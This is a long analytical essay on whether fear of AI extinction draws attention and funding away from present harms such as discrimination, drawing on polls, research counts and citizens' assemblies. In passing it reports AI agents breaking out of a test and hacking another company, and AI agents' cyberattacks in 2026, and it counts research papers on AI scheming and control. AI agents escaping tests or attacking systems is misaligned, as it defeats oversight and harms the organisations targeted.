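Women are more pessimistic than men about what AI will do over the next 20 years, according to Pew Research Center's *Women are more negative about the future of AI than men* (2026). Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, and also found that women worried more about AI's negative effects, as did people on lower incomes. The optimists were disproportionately male and well off. These findings concern AI in general, not extinction, but they give little support to the idea that fear of AI is mainly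 a concern of wealthy men.

The largest recent change is that liberals have become more worried than conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that in 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this. By 2026, it was 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives. A *Politico* poll from September 2026 found a smaller gap, with 72% of people on the left and 61% on the right seeing at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, according to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026).

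There is little evidence from outside rich countries. Coleman and colleagues' Chinese sample was small, and the fear can't be called universal until people in countries such as Nigeria and Bangladesh have been asked about it. Sharing the fear also doesn't give people influence over the agenda. A cleaner in Ohio may be as frightened of AI as a professor at Oxford, but has had no say in which dangers a summit discusses.

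### Did worry about other harms fall?

By September 2026, extinction had become about as prominent a topic as it is likely to get without a catastrophe. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. If people can worry only a fixed amount, their concern about AI's other effects should have dropped.

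Present harms have not lost attention to talk of extinction. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), based on a survey that June, reports that worry about job losses was rising. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in mid-September that Americans were still widely concerned about jobs, although most also worried that AI models would act on their own to hurt people. According to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, about two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025. Democrats also became more worried about extinction at around the same time. Ordinary harms were already the more common worry in YouGov's March survey, in which 84% of Americans were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on privacy,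 roughly twice as many as feared that technology would end the human race.

Fear of extinction doesn't seem to have made people trust AI companies more. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in their leaders. Asked which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

Together with the experiments, these polls make it hard to believe that talk of extinction has drawn public concern away from jobs, privacy or misinformation. They are weaker evidence about harms that fall on a minority. Most voters have a job and an electricity bill and will keep worrying about both whatever else is in the news, but a patient turned down by an algorithm depends on other people's sympathy, which may be easier to lose.

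### What governments did

After warnings of extinction reached the front pages in the spring of 2023, American officials continued to address present-day harms. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered discrimination, privacy, fraud and job losses as well as the most powerful models. Members of Congress introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and interference in elections. Campaign groups also continued to receive funding, at least at first. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year as its 2021 grant.

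The Bletchley Park summit that November fits the hypothesis better. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects close to catastrophe, and one with democracy, human rights and fairness. The British organisers had said beforehand that national governments and existing international bodies were better placed to handle bias and misinformation. That was a defensible way to plan two days of talks, but whether it drew attention away from those problems depends on what the governments and other bodies did next.

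Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) examined the critics' argument step by step in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. In their reconstruction, critics claim that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to write laws for future systems. The argument's other premise is that if all this happens, real harms lose attention. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

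Swoboda and colleagues accept that investment in generative AI soared to $25.2 billion in 2023, but think the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Executives are prominent in AI policy debates, as tobacco and energy executives were in theirs, though those executives usually played risks down. Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence that companies keep steering discussion towards the future. When Google's image generator produced historically false pictures in 2024, for instance, the company took the feature offline. That year, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several laws against deepfakes and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk.

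That last piece of evidence is now out of date. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, and New York followed with the RAISE Act, so legislators do now write laws about catastrophe. But two weeks after SB 53, Newsom signed a law requiring companion chatbots to have safeguards for users who talk about suicide, and California's civil rights rules on hiring software took effect that October. If attention to catastrophe crowded out other subjects, California should be neglecting chatbots and hiring software, but it is among the most active states on both. The critics need comparisons like this to support their claim, and this one counts against it, though only weakly, because a state with a large legislature and many technology firms might regulate everything more.

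The timing of the worst setbacks doesn't fit the hypothesis either. The biggest American retreat on discrimination came under President Trump, who has called AI doom a hoax. He revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, and disparate-impact cases became a low priority. In Britain, bias was part of the institute's remit when talk of extinction was at its height, and was removed only when ministers wanted to emphasise national security. The patients and job applicants who lost out in both countries have more reason to blame their governments' other priorities than talk of extinction.

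Swoboda and colleagues show that four routes to distraction are poorly supported, but their case has a gap, because present harms could also lose attention simply through limited staff. Suppose an agency has 20 investigators and a new law requires it to assign five of them to frontier models without extra money. It will investigate about a quarter fewer complaints, even if nobody has hyped anything or tried to change the subject. Swoboda and colleagues concede that "some" distraction is possible, and give the example of a developer deciding whether to spend effort on cleaning biased and toxic material out of training data. That effort could reduce discrimination but do nothing about a machine that escapes control.

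Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. Readers can check the evidence, but a party with a stake in the debate chose which versions of the argument to answer.

### What scientists study

Silva and Oduro made by far the largest count of research papers. They collected 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025, and used a language model to classify them from their titles and abstracts. AI safety grew from 34 papers in 2020 (0.5% of that year's total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%) and overtook AI ethics. They describe AI safety as "overshadowing" AI ethics.

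Their own figures suggest a milder conclusion, that safety gained share from the rest of machine learning and not from ethics. Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 and stayed between 5% and 7% of the total, while papers on neither subject fell from about 95% of the total to about 88%. However, at the seven mainstream conferences, which exclude the three that specialise in ethics, the share of ethics papers had fallen to 4.2% by 2025, which does point towards displacement.

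A steady share could also hide a real loss. Suppose one in ten of the safety papers from 2025 would have been about ethics if nobody had feared a catastrophe. Ethics would then have had 1,341 papers, or 6.7% of the total, instead of 6.0%. Both figures are within the range of ethics' share since 2020, so this kind of count could not detect a loss of 128 papers in a single year.

It is also doubtful how much of the new safety research is about extinction. Silva and Oduro found only 28 safety papers in six years, out of 2,182, on the subjects closest to catastrophe: 14 on scheming and deception by AI models, 11 on tests for dangerous capabilities, two on controlling models that may be untrustworthy, and one on biological risk. Almost three-quarters of safety papers were about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or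 training models to behave as intended. A company would want much of that work done even if it expected its chatbots to stay harmless. The count surely understates the whole field's work on catastrophe, because it leaves out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports, where researchers publish much of their work on scheming and weapons. But at the main conferences, fear of extinction can't have taken many places from research on discrimination, because so few papers were about extinction's likely causes.

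### How the definition shapes the count

None of the 2,182 safety papers named Black or African-diaspora communities in its abstract, and only eight mentioned race. Silva and Oduro treat this as a sign of whose safety the field's researchers have in mind.

Part of the result comes from how Silva and Oduro sorted the papers. They defined AI safety narrowly, following the scope of companies' frontier safety frameworks. Under their rules, a paper on social bias in language models counts as ethics unless it treats bias mainly as a safety problem of the most advanced models. A paper about a chatbot's prejudice against Black users would therefore usually be labelled ethics rather than safety. Silva and Oduro acknowledge this and offer three checks that they consider independent of the labels. But one of these, how often safety papers mention race, depends on which papers they had already labelled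 as safety.

The check on vocabulary is much better. They took all 254 papers that focused on race, whatever their label, and looked at how each abstract described the harm. Only three used the language of safety. Some of the others had found that filters for toxic language, or the training meant to make models behave well, worked badly for speakers of African American English. Although a safety measure was causing the harm in those cases, the researchers still described it as bias. Relabelling these papers would raise the count above zero without changing a single experiment, so the zero shouldn't be given too much weight. But wording affects who reads a paper, and an engineer who builds such filters may never look at the conference where the criticism appears.

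The number of ethics papers on racial harm rose from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025 while safety research also grew, and their share of ethics research stayed between 5% and 7%. More than half of all race-focused papers appeared at the three ethics conferences, which publish 2.5% of the papers in the collection. Safety researchers published only 63 papers at those conferences in six years. These figures are much stronger evidence that the two groups work separately than that one has replaced the other.

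### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured that separation through co-authorship. They identified 6,442 papers on safety or ethics at 12 conferences from 2020 to 2025, and mapped the links between the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of them. Of the collaborations they mapped, 83.1% were between people in the same camp. If authors in two camps of similar size paired up at random, the figure would be about 50%.

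Roytburg and Miller used a broader definition of safety, which includes making models robust to unusual inputs and explaining their decisions. Silva and Oduro compared 4,317 papers that appear in both collections and agreed with 81% of the ethics labels but only 27% of the safety labels. Research on robustness was already common in 2020, so under the broader definition safety would probably have started from a higher level and grown less.

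The split is real, but Roytburg and Miller describe it as deeper than their numbers show. Researchers usually write papers with others who study the same thing, and Roytburg and Miller don't compare the 83% with the figure for any other pair of neighbouring specialties. About half of the authors in the network had published work that used terms from both fields. Roytburg and Miller also stress that the connection between the camps depends on a few people, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors that join a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 53%, so the network would depend on a few busy collaborators whatever its members studied. Better evidence of separation is that 16.9% of pairs from opposite camps are connected by five or fewer links, compared with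 21.5% when the labels are shuffled.

Co-authorship data can't show whether either camp has drawn people from the other. If safety is displacing ethics, it is probably doing so among newcomers. A student who starts a doctorate in 2026 might choose interpretability over hiring discrimination because private donors to AI causes give far more money to safety, and because AI companies are recruiting. There would then be one fewer person studying why software rejects some job applicants, even though no ethics researcher had changed fields and the number of ethics papers could still be rising. To measure that loss, somebody would have to track students' choices and read rejected grant applications.

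## How could more people and more harms be brought into the decision?

Some researchers want to widen the concept of existential risk to cover more of today's harms. If funders thought that hiring discrimination could contribute to a catastrophe, for example, a doctoral student who passes over it because the money is in AI safety might study it instead. Other researchers care more about who applies the concept, and want a larger and more varied group to decide which dangers come first. Either reform could happen without the other, since a committee of Oxford philosophers could adopt a wider concept and an assembly of randomly chosen citizens could keep the narrow one.

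### From direct risks to weak societies

In *The Precipice*, Ord distinguishes existential risks from "risk factors", which make an existential catastrophe more likely without causing one directly. A war between great powers is a risk factor because it could push governments into building and using more dangerous weapons. Ord would devote some resources to risk factors but gives priority to direct risks.

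Cremer and Kemp object that nobody understands societies well enough to draw this line. Economists struggle to forecast output even a year ahead, so nobody can confidently say which global catastrophes would permanently change humanity's course. Cremer and Kemp also think the line favours speculative dangers. Researchers can call AI a direct risk because they can tell a complete story in which machines kill everyone that nobody can yet rule out. The data already rule out many such stories about climate change. A field that looks for one hazard that kills everybody, they write, "will end up writing science fiction". That charge is weaker now than it was in 2021, because AI agents have since broken out of a test and hacked another company, but the steps from there to extinction remain speculative.

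Their alternative comes from climate science and disaster research, where analysts divide a risk into four parts:

- **Hazard:** the event or process that could do harm, such as a new virus.
- **Vulnerability:** the weaknesses that let it do damage, such as hospitals with no spare beds.
- **Exposure:** the people and systems in its path, such as crowded cities with busy airports.
- **Response:** the harm that countermeasures do, such as emergency powers that a government never gives up.

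One example is cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The particles don't seem to threaten humanity directly. But if they were offsetting a lot of warming, and a nuclear war or solar flare stopped the spraying for years, temperatures would rise rapidly in a world already in crisis. A list of only direct risks would include the war but leave out the spraying.

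Suppose, for illustration, that a pandemic and a war each have a 2% chance of happening this century, and that society has a 50% chance of collapsing permanently if either does. The total risk is about 2%. Halving the chance of the pandemic removes half a percentage point. Halving the chance of collapse removes a whole point, because food reserves, working hospitals and public trust help in both disasters. The best use of a budget may therefore be to reduce a weakness that no list of direct risks mentions.

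This way of thinking includes some present-day harms. If software wrongly blocks people from seeing a doctor, they may stop trusting hospitals, and health officials will find it harder to reach them in an outbreak.

### Catastrophe by accumulation

In a 2022 paper, Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen applied the idea of risk factors to AI. They proposed that AI already in use could make existential catastrophes more likely, even if nobody ever builds a superintelligent machine. They focused on how AI can shift power between states, companies and citizens, and how it can corrupt the information people need to respond to dangers such as pandemics and nuclear crises.

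In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) describes how harms from AI could themselves cause an existential catastrophe. A "decisive" catastrophe is an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent machine. In an "accumulative" catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken the systems people depend on until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

Her scenario takes place in 2040, after several kinds of harm have been building up for years. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible. Criminals use insecure household devices to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Democracies have adopted mass surveillance, so people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the world economy has split into American and Chinese blocs. Profiling software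 routinely treats some people unjustly. The collapse then goes as follows:

1. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents, and billions of people lose electricity.
2. Financial markets, already unstable, crash.
3. Protests and riots spread, and the divisions that disinformation has created make it harder to restore order.
4. Minor faults in AI systems get worse under the strain and disrupt hospitals and communications.
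5. Governments are too busy at home to help one another, regional conflicts grow into wars, and civilisation may never recover.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, as Covid-19 demonstrated. The pandemic showed how quickly trouble can spread, but it is poor evidence for permanent collapse, because most economies were growing again within two years. Her scenario also relies on an attack that blacks out three continents, which would be a disaster in any society, so it doesn't establish that small harms are enough to cause collapse.

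Disinformation and insecure devices drive the story's plot, while unjust profiling is part of the background and isn't needed for any of the five steps. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that some social risks have no existential implications.

She recommends central control of the most advanced AI, similar to the controls on nuclear weapons, and a network of agencies that monitor particular sectors and share their findings. Financial regulators already watch for dangers that build up across many banks. An agency of this kind could add up a million wrong medical refusals, which a law written around a "single incident" would not cover.

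### Harms that count only as causes

The refused patients might still object that this includes them for the wrong reason. Suppose the screening software, whose mistakes kill 100 people, also raises the chance of human extinction by one in a billion because it weakens trust in hospitals. If only the eight billion people now alive count, the added risk amounts to eight deaths in expectation, and the 100 patients make up most of the total. If 10¹⁶ future people count as well, the same added risk amounts to ten million lives lost in expectation, and the patients' deaths hardly affect the total. The software's place in the ranking would then depend on a guess about hospitals and extinction. If a researcher lowered that guess to zero, the software would drop off the list even though its mistakes still killed 100 people.

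The island nation does even worse, because an atoll with a few thousand inhabitants could disappear without weakening any system that the rest of the world relies on. Its people's claim is based on what they would lose, and neither the four-part model nor the accumulative one gives that loss any extra weight.

Another objection is that the wider concept may not help anyone rank threats. Unemployment, loneliness and bad schools all weaken a society a little, so an advocate could call any of them a risk factor, and a list of 300 risk factors would be little more use to a minister than no list. Cremer and Kemp partly avoid this by asking how much a process raises the overall chance of extinction, and by what plausible routes, instead of whether it is an existential risk. The answers would produce a ranking if anybody could measure them. But Cremer and Kemp also criticise the field for relying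 on subjective probabilities, and an estimate of how much disinformation adds to the risk of extinction would be at least as subjective as Ord's one-in-ten estimate for AI.

The wider concept is most useful for choosing between ways of preventing a catastrophe. It gives funders a good reason to pay for secure software, spare hospital beds and reliable news. Laws and budgets that count the losses of patients and islanders directly would help them more than the concept would.

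### Letting the public decide

Cremer and Kemp consider democracy the most important of their reforms. They want researchers to submit policy recommendations to assemblies of ordinary citizens and wait for their approval. They also want more surveys of the public and more varied recruitment in a field whose senior members are largely moral philosophers. Part of their case is the argument from representation, but they also expect democratic decisions to be better.

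One reason is that voters restrain their leaders. Cremer and Kemp argue that democracies prevent famines and make war less likely, and that surveys find little public support for using nuclear weapons. The claim about nuclear weapons is doubtful. Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino reported in 2017 that a clear majority of Americans in a survey experiment would approve of a nuclear attack that killed two million Iranian civilians if it saved 20,000 American soldiers.

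Their other reason is that varied groups reason better. They cite Lu Hong and Scott Page, whose models suggest that a diverse group can outperform a less diverse group of individually better problem-solvers. Page also uses a simple identity, in which all the errors are squared:

error of the group's average = average error of its members − spread of their guesses

Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 10%, and three people guess 4%, 10% and 22%. Their squared errors are 36, 0 and 144, which average 60. Their guesses average 12%, and the average squared distance from that is 56. Subtracting 56 from 60 gives the group's squared error, which is 4. The group is much more accurate than its typical member, though less accurate than the person who guessed correctly. New members help only if they make different mistakes from everyone else.

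The identity applies only to questions with a correct answer. It supports asking a wider range of people how likely a pandemic is, but it can't settle whether a peaceful society that has stopped inventing things would be a catastrophe, because people who disagree about that want different futures.

### What people chose

In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked 1,000 Americans, matched to the population by age, gender, income and region, what mattered most in making AI safe for the public. Participants compared pairs drawn from 136 statements (*Participatory AI Risk Prioritization*, 2023). The top-ranked statement was that people should fully understand AI and not rely too heavily on something they don't understand. A call for sufficient regulation came second, and a proposal to scrap regulations and let AI "run wild" came last. Statements about oversight, understanding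 and governance generally ranked higher than statements about specific risks. Among the risks, people were most worried about misuse, such as misinformation and help with violence.

The organisers wrote 92 of the statements and participants added the other 44, including all of the top five. This is a good argument for letting people propose options as well as vote on them. But the organisers also removed statements they couldn't act on, such as one that humankind should not be dabbling in AI at all. This gave them a small degree of control over the agenda, and it means the ranking can't show how many participants would have preferred to stop AI development.

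OpenAI agreed in advance to meet some of the participants, consider the results and respond, but it did not promise to do what they asked. Six people attended the meeting.

AI companies have given the public more influence over how their models behave. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) trained a model on principles that about 1,000 Americans had helped to write. The model was less biased on nine social dimensions and performed equally well on other tasks. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on disability rights, to the rules for its Claude 3 models. According to OpenAI's *Collective Alignment*, the company surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide and used their answers to revise its rules for models. OpenAI also gave grants to ten teams to test democratic methods. In one resulting experiment, *Democratic Policy Development using Collective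 Dialogues and AI* (2023), between 75% and 81% of people supported the policy guidelines it produced, with at least 70% support in every age group, religion, race and political party. None of these exercises let the public decide whether a company should build a more powerful model.

Citizens' assemblies give people more time to deliberate. In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland met for four days, heard from experts and politicians, and drafted some 20 proposals. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) also reports a survey of 734 people taken before the assembly. Of these, 81% were very or extremely concerned about malicious uses of AI, 77% about deepfakes and disinformation, 63% about AI becoming too powerful or uncontrollable, 59% about job losses and 50% about biased decisions.

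The assembly asked for a federal AI office, a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, a label for work made by humans, independent audits and a task force on cybercrime. It wanted limits on AI's power to make decisions by itself, but none of its detailed proposals dealt specifically with a system that escapes control. The organisers call the results a working basis for further discussion, and no authority had to adopt any of them.

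Assemblies organised by governments reach decision-makers more directly, but have no more power. About 150 randomly selected people from all 27 EU countries gave the European Commission 23 recommendations after a three-month process that included discussions of AI and crisis preparedness. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports that the Commission will use them to "inform" its work. In Snohomish County, Washington State, randomly selected residents drew up guidelines for the local government's use of AI. Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* says they presented their report to the county council in July 2026.

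Asking citizens for proposals doesn't guarantee that a government will adopt them. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 2019–2020 citizens' convention on climate "without filter", but his government rejected some and weakened many others. Members later gave the government's response an average score of 3.3 out of 10.

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a body with more power. A council of 100 randomly selected Americans would spend three months learning about AI, then choose three "constitutions", documents that set out the values a model should follow. To win certain federal contracts, a company would have to train its models on one of them. This would give citizens real influence over companies, but the council could only choose among constitutions submitted by AI companies, research organisations and members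 of the public who collected 100,000 signatures, not draft its own.

### Judging a danger nobody has seen

People often judge a danger by how easily they can remember an example, and nobody can remember human extinction. In a study by Coleman and colleagues, participants gave extinction no higher priority after a short lesson in expected value, so explaining the field's arguments to an assembly might not change its priorities much.

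Cremer and Kemp reply that citizens are often more cautious than their governments. They note the common complaint that the public is too afraid of genetically modified crops and nuclear power, which does not suggest that people are indifferent to catastrophe. But this answers only half of the objection, because people can also misjudge a risk by fearing it too much. Coal kills far more people than nuclear power for the same amount of electricity, so more people will die if a public closes reactors and burns coal instead.

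Experts also misjudge unfamiliar risks, as forecasters did when they underestimated AI progress. It would be sensible for experts to estimate how likely a disaster is and what each measure would achieve, and for citizens to decide how much risk to accept and what to give up. Xiyue (2026) argues in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* that supporting public deliberation in general doesn't settle which AI questions suit an assembly.

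The division still gives experts considerable influence, because citizens learn about the subject from them. Cremer and Kemp say that people often become more concerned about a problem, and readier to act, when they deliberate about it. The Swiss participants instead came away with a more favourable view of AI. They may have learned that some of their fears were exaggerated, but the institution that organised the assembly does AI research, and one of its professors gave the opening talk. Participants rated its neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, though people new to a subject can't easily tell what a speaker has left out.

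### People who cannot attend

People who have not been born yet cannot sit in an assembly, so others have to speak for them. In 2015 the Japanese town of Yahaba asked some residents to plan its future as if they were living in 2060. They favoured more ambitious long-term projects, while groups who spoke as themselves concentrated on present needs. Since 2016 Wales has had a commissioner for future generations, whose job includes advising public bodies on the long-term effects of their decisions.

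These methods work best where people can safely guess what future generations will want. For example, residents in 2060 will need clean water, but nobody knows whether they will want to become posthuman.

Most people alive today can't attend either. The Global Assembly of 2021 tried to address this by choosing 100 people from around the world by lottery to discuss the climate crisis. The lottery followed the distribution of the world's population, so most members came from Asia and Africa. They presented a declaration at that year's UN climate conference in Glasgow, but no government had agreed to follow it. An assembly on extinction risk could recruit its members the same way, but would face the same problem.

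The UN's scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly set up in August 2025, is a more permanent body. Its 40 members come from different regions, including poorer countries, but they are specialists. The Russian news site Mail.ru reports that the panel's first assessment calls the concentration of AI development and profits in a few countries and companies a threat to democracy and human rights, and warns that AI models tend to support only a few of the world's more than 7,000 languages and that many developing countries are effectively excluded. These concerns are much closer to the critics' than to those in most companies' safety frameworks. The panel can advise governments but can't make them act.

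### Who gets into the room

A professor from Nairobi on a UN panel may know little about the life of a worker across the city who filters violent images for an AI company. In the 2022 book *Elite Capture*, the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò explains why adding such members may not help the worst off. Elite capture happens when a well-placed few take control of resources or institutions that could serve many people and use them for their own interests. Táíwò criticises the habit of deferring to whichever members of a disadvantaged group are present. Those members have usually had advantages that others in the group lacked, and deferring to them does nothing for people who are absent.

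This selection can begin even with a random draw, as it did for the Swiss assembly. The organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses, but only 177 people, about one in 40, said they were willing and available for four days. The organisers drew the members from these volunteers.

| Group | Number | University-educated | On the political right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered the survey | 734 | 44.0% | 11.2% |
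| Willing to attend | 177 | 49.2% | 6.8% |
| Attended | 40 | 37.5% | 8.1% |

The volunteers were better educated and less right-wing than the other respondents. The organisers used a weighted draw to correct for this, but it could balance only the characteristics they had measured. Very few of the members were unemployed, most came from households with enough money, and they voted regularly. A cleaner with two jobs is unlikely to give up two weekends to take part, but may know more than most people about what happens when software schedules people's work.

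Organisers can reduce the problem by paying participants, providing childcare and interpreters, and recruiting in person. OpenAI says the teams it funded had to work out how to reach people without good internet access. Organisers could also reserve places for people harmed in a particular way, such as patients turned down by an algorithm. This would add knowledge that a random sample of 40 people would almost certainly miss, but the patients would still need enough support to challenge the experts.

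Other bodies do not try to sample at random. A 2026 report from Edinburgh recommends a permanent, Britain-wide citizens' assembly on AI. Data-Driven Innovation's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* says the recommendation came from a one-day meeting of 99 stakeholders, so the people who called for a public voice were mostly there because of their positions.

Táíwò's remedy is to build organisations that get results for people who will never take part in the decisions. One of his examples is Flint, Michigan, where officials insisted that the poisoned tap water was safe. Residents worked with outside scientists to test the water and prove it was unsafe. They needed laboratories and allies more than a seat on the state's committee. Patients refused by software would similarly need access to its decisions to prove that it was wrong.

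### A broad movement or a narrow one

Most people who press governments for AI safety laws work for campaign groups and are not chosen by lottery. These groups have to decide whether to focus on extinction or work with people who have other complaints about AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discuss this choice in a 2026 essay for their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They think warnings of extinction are sincere but wrong and harm the cause of AI safety.

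Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the safety movement that governments spend far too little on preventing disasters. A 2019 report for the World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated that adequate pandemic preparation would cost $1–2 per person per year in most countries. Since 2009, at least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations on the subject, and governments never carried out most of them. The Lloyd's insurance market doesn't cover severe state-backed cyberattacks, because the losses could exceed what insurers can absorb. Narayanan and Kapoor also take Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk seriously. For example, chatbots send far fewer readers to news sites than search engines did, which speeds up the decline of journalism.

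Narayanan and Kapoor think AI amplifies weaknesses that already exist, so they want to strengthen society rather than rely on training models to behave. This is close to Cremer and Kemp's emphasis on vulnerability, and people could support it without believing in superintelligence. But Narayanan and Kapoor think the news media favour the more dramatic danger. The AI agents' cyberattacks in the summer of 2026 got a few headlines, while Jacob Coxon's resignation and predictions of extinction got far more.

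However, an existential warning may attract a week of news coverage without recruiting many campaigners. The forum post *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a randomised trial in March 2026, in which the Social Change Lab asked 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. Extinction came last, with a score of 14 out of 100. The largest protest the campaign group PauseAI had held, in London that February, drew about 300 people. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Gallup polls in which only about half a percent of Americans call AI or advancing technology the country's most important problem.

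People who expect extinction have a good reason to resist a wider agenda. If machines are likely to kill everyone, better pandemic plans and insurance won't be enough. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, argues against the claim that companies invented the danger, but he cites a survey that also makes the warnings hard to dismiss with confidence, despite the limits of such surveys. In that 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power.

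Much of the disagreement is about whether people will get a second chance. Zack Korman, a security expert, has written that the focus on extinction "is going to get people killed". He expects security failures to do serious harm first, which would give people time to learn and fight back. In *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, the host, Shapira, replies that he can't see who could shut down every company's systems in time. On Korman's view, a broad movement that improves ordinary security is also the best protection against extinction. If Shapira is right, though, the movement has to stop the most dangerous systems before anyone builds them, and a long list of other demands could get in the way.

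Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits the insiders behind the narrow approach with results such as President Biden's executive order and Britain's AI institute. But President Trump soon revoked the order, with little public protest. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, also in Transformer, argues that the field has long excluded the public by design and may have to give up some control over its message to gain wider support. Some people in the movement fear that it could become too broad. Parents, trade unions and safety researchers could all march for "safe AI" while wanting different laws, and end up with one that does little for any of them.

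Leicht's *The Flood* describes the Great American AI Act, a draft bill from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte that would turn the strictest state rules on frontier AI into federal law and, in exchange, override many other state laws on AI. Leicht says that only a handful of safety groups work on AI policy in Washington, and that most of them think alike. They might reasonably accept the exchange if catastrophe is their only concern. But if the overridden laws included rules on hiring software, rejected job applicants would lose those protections, and a movement that included them would need their agreement before accepting the deal.
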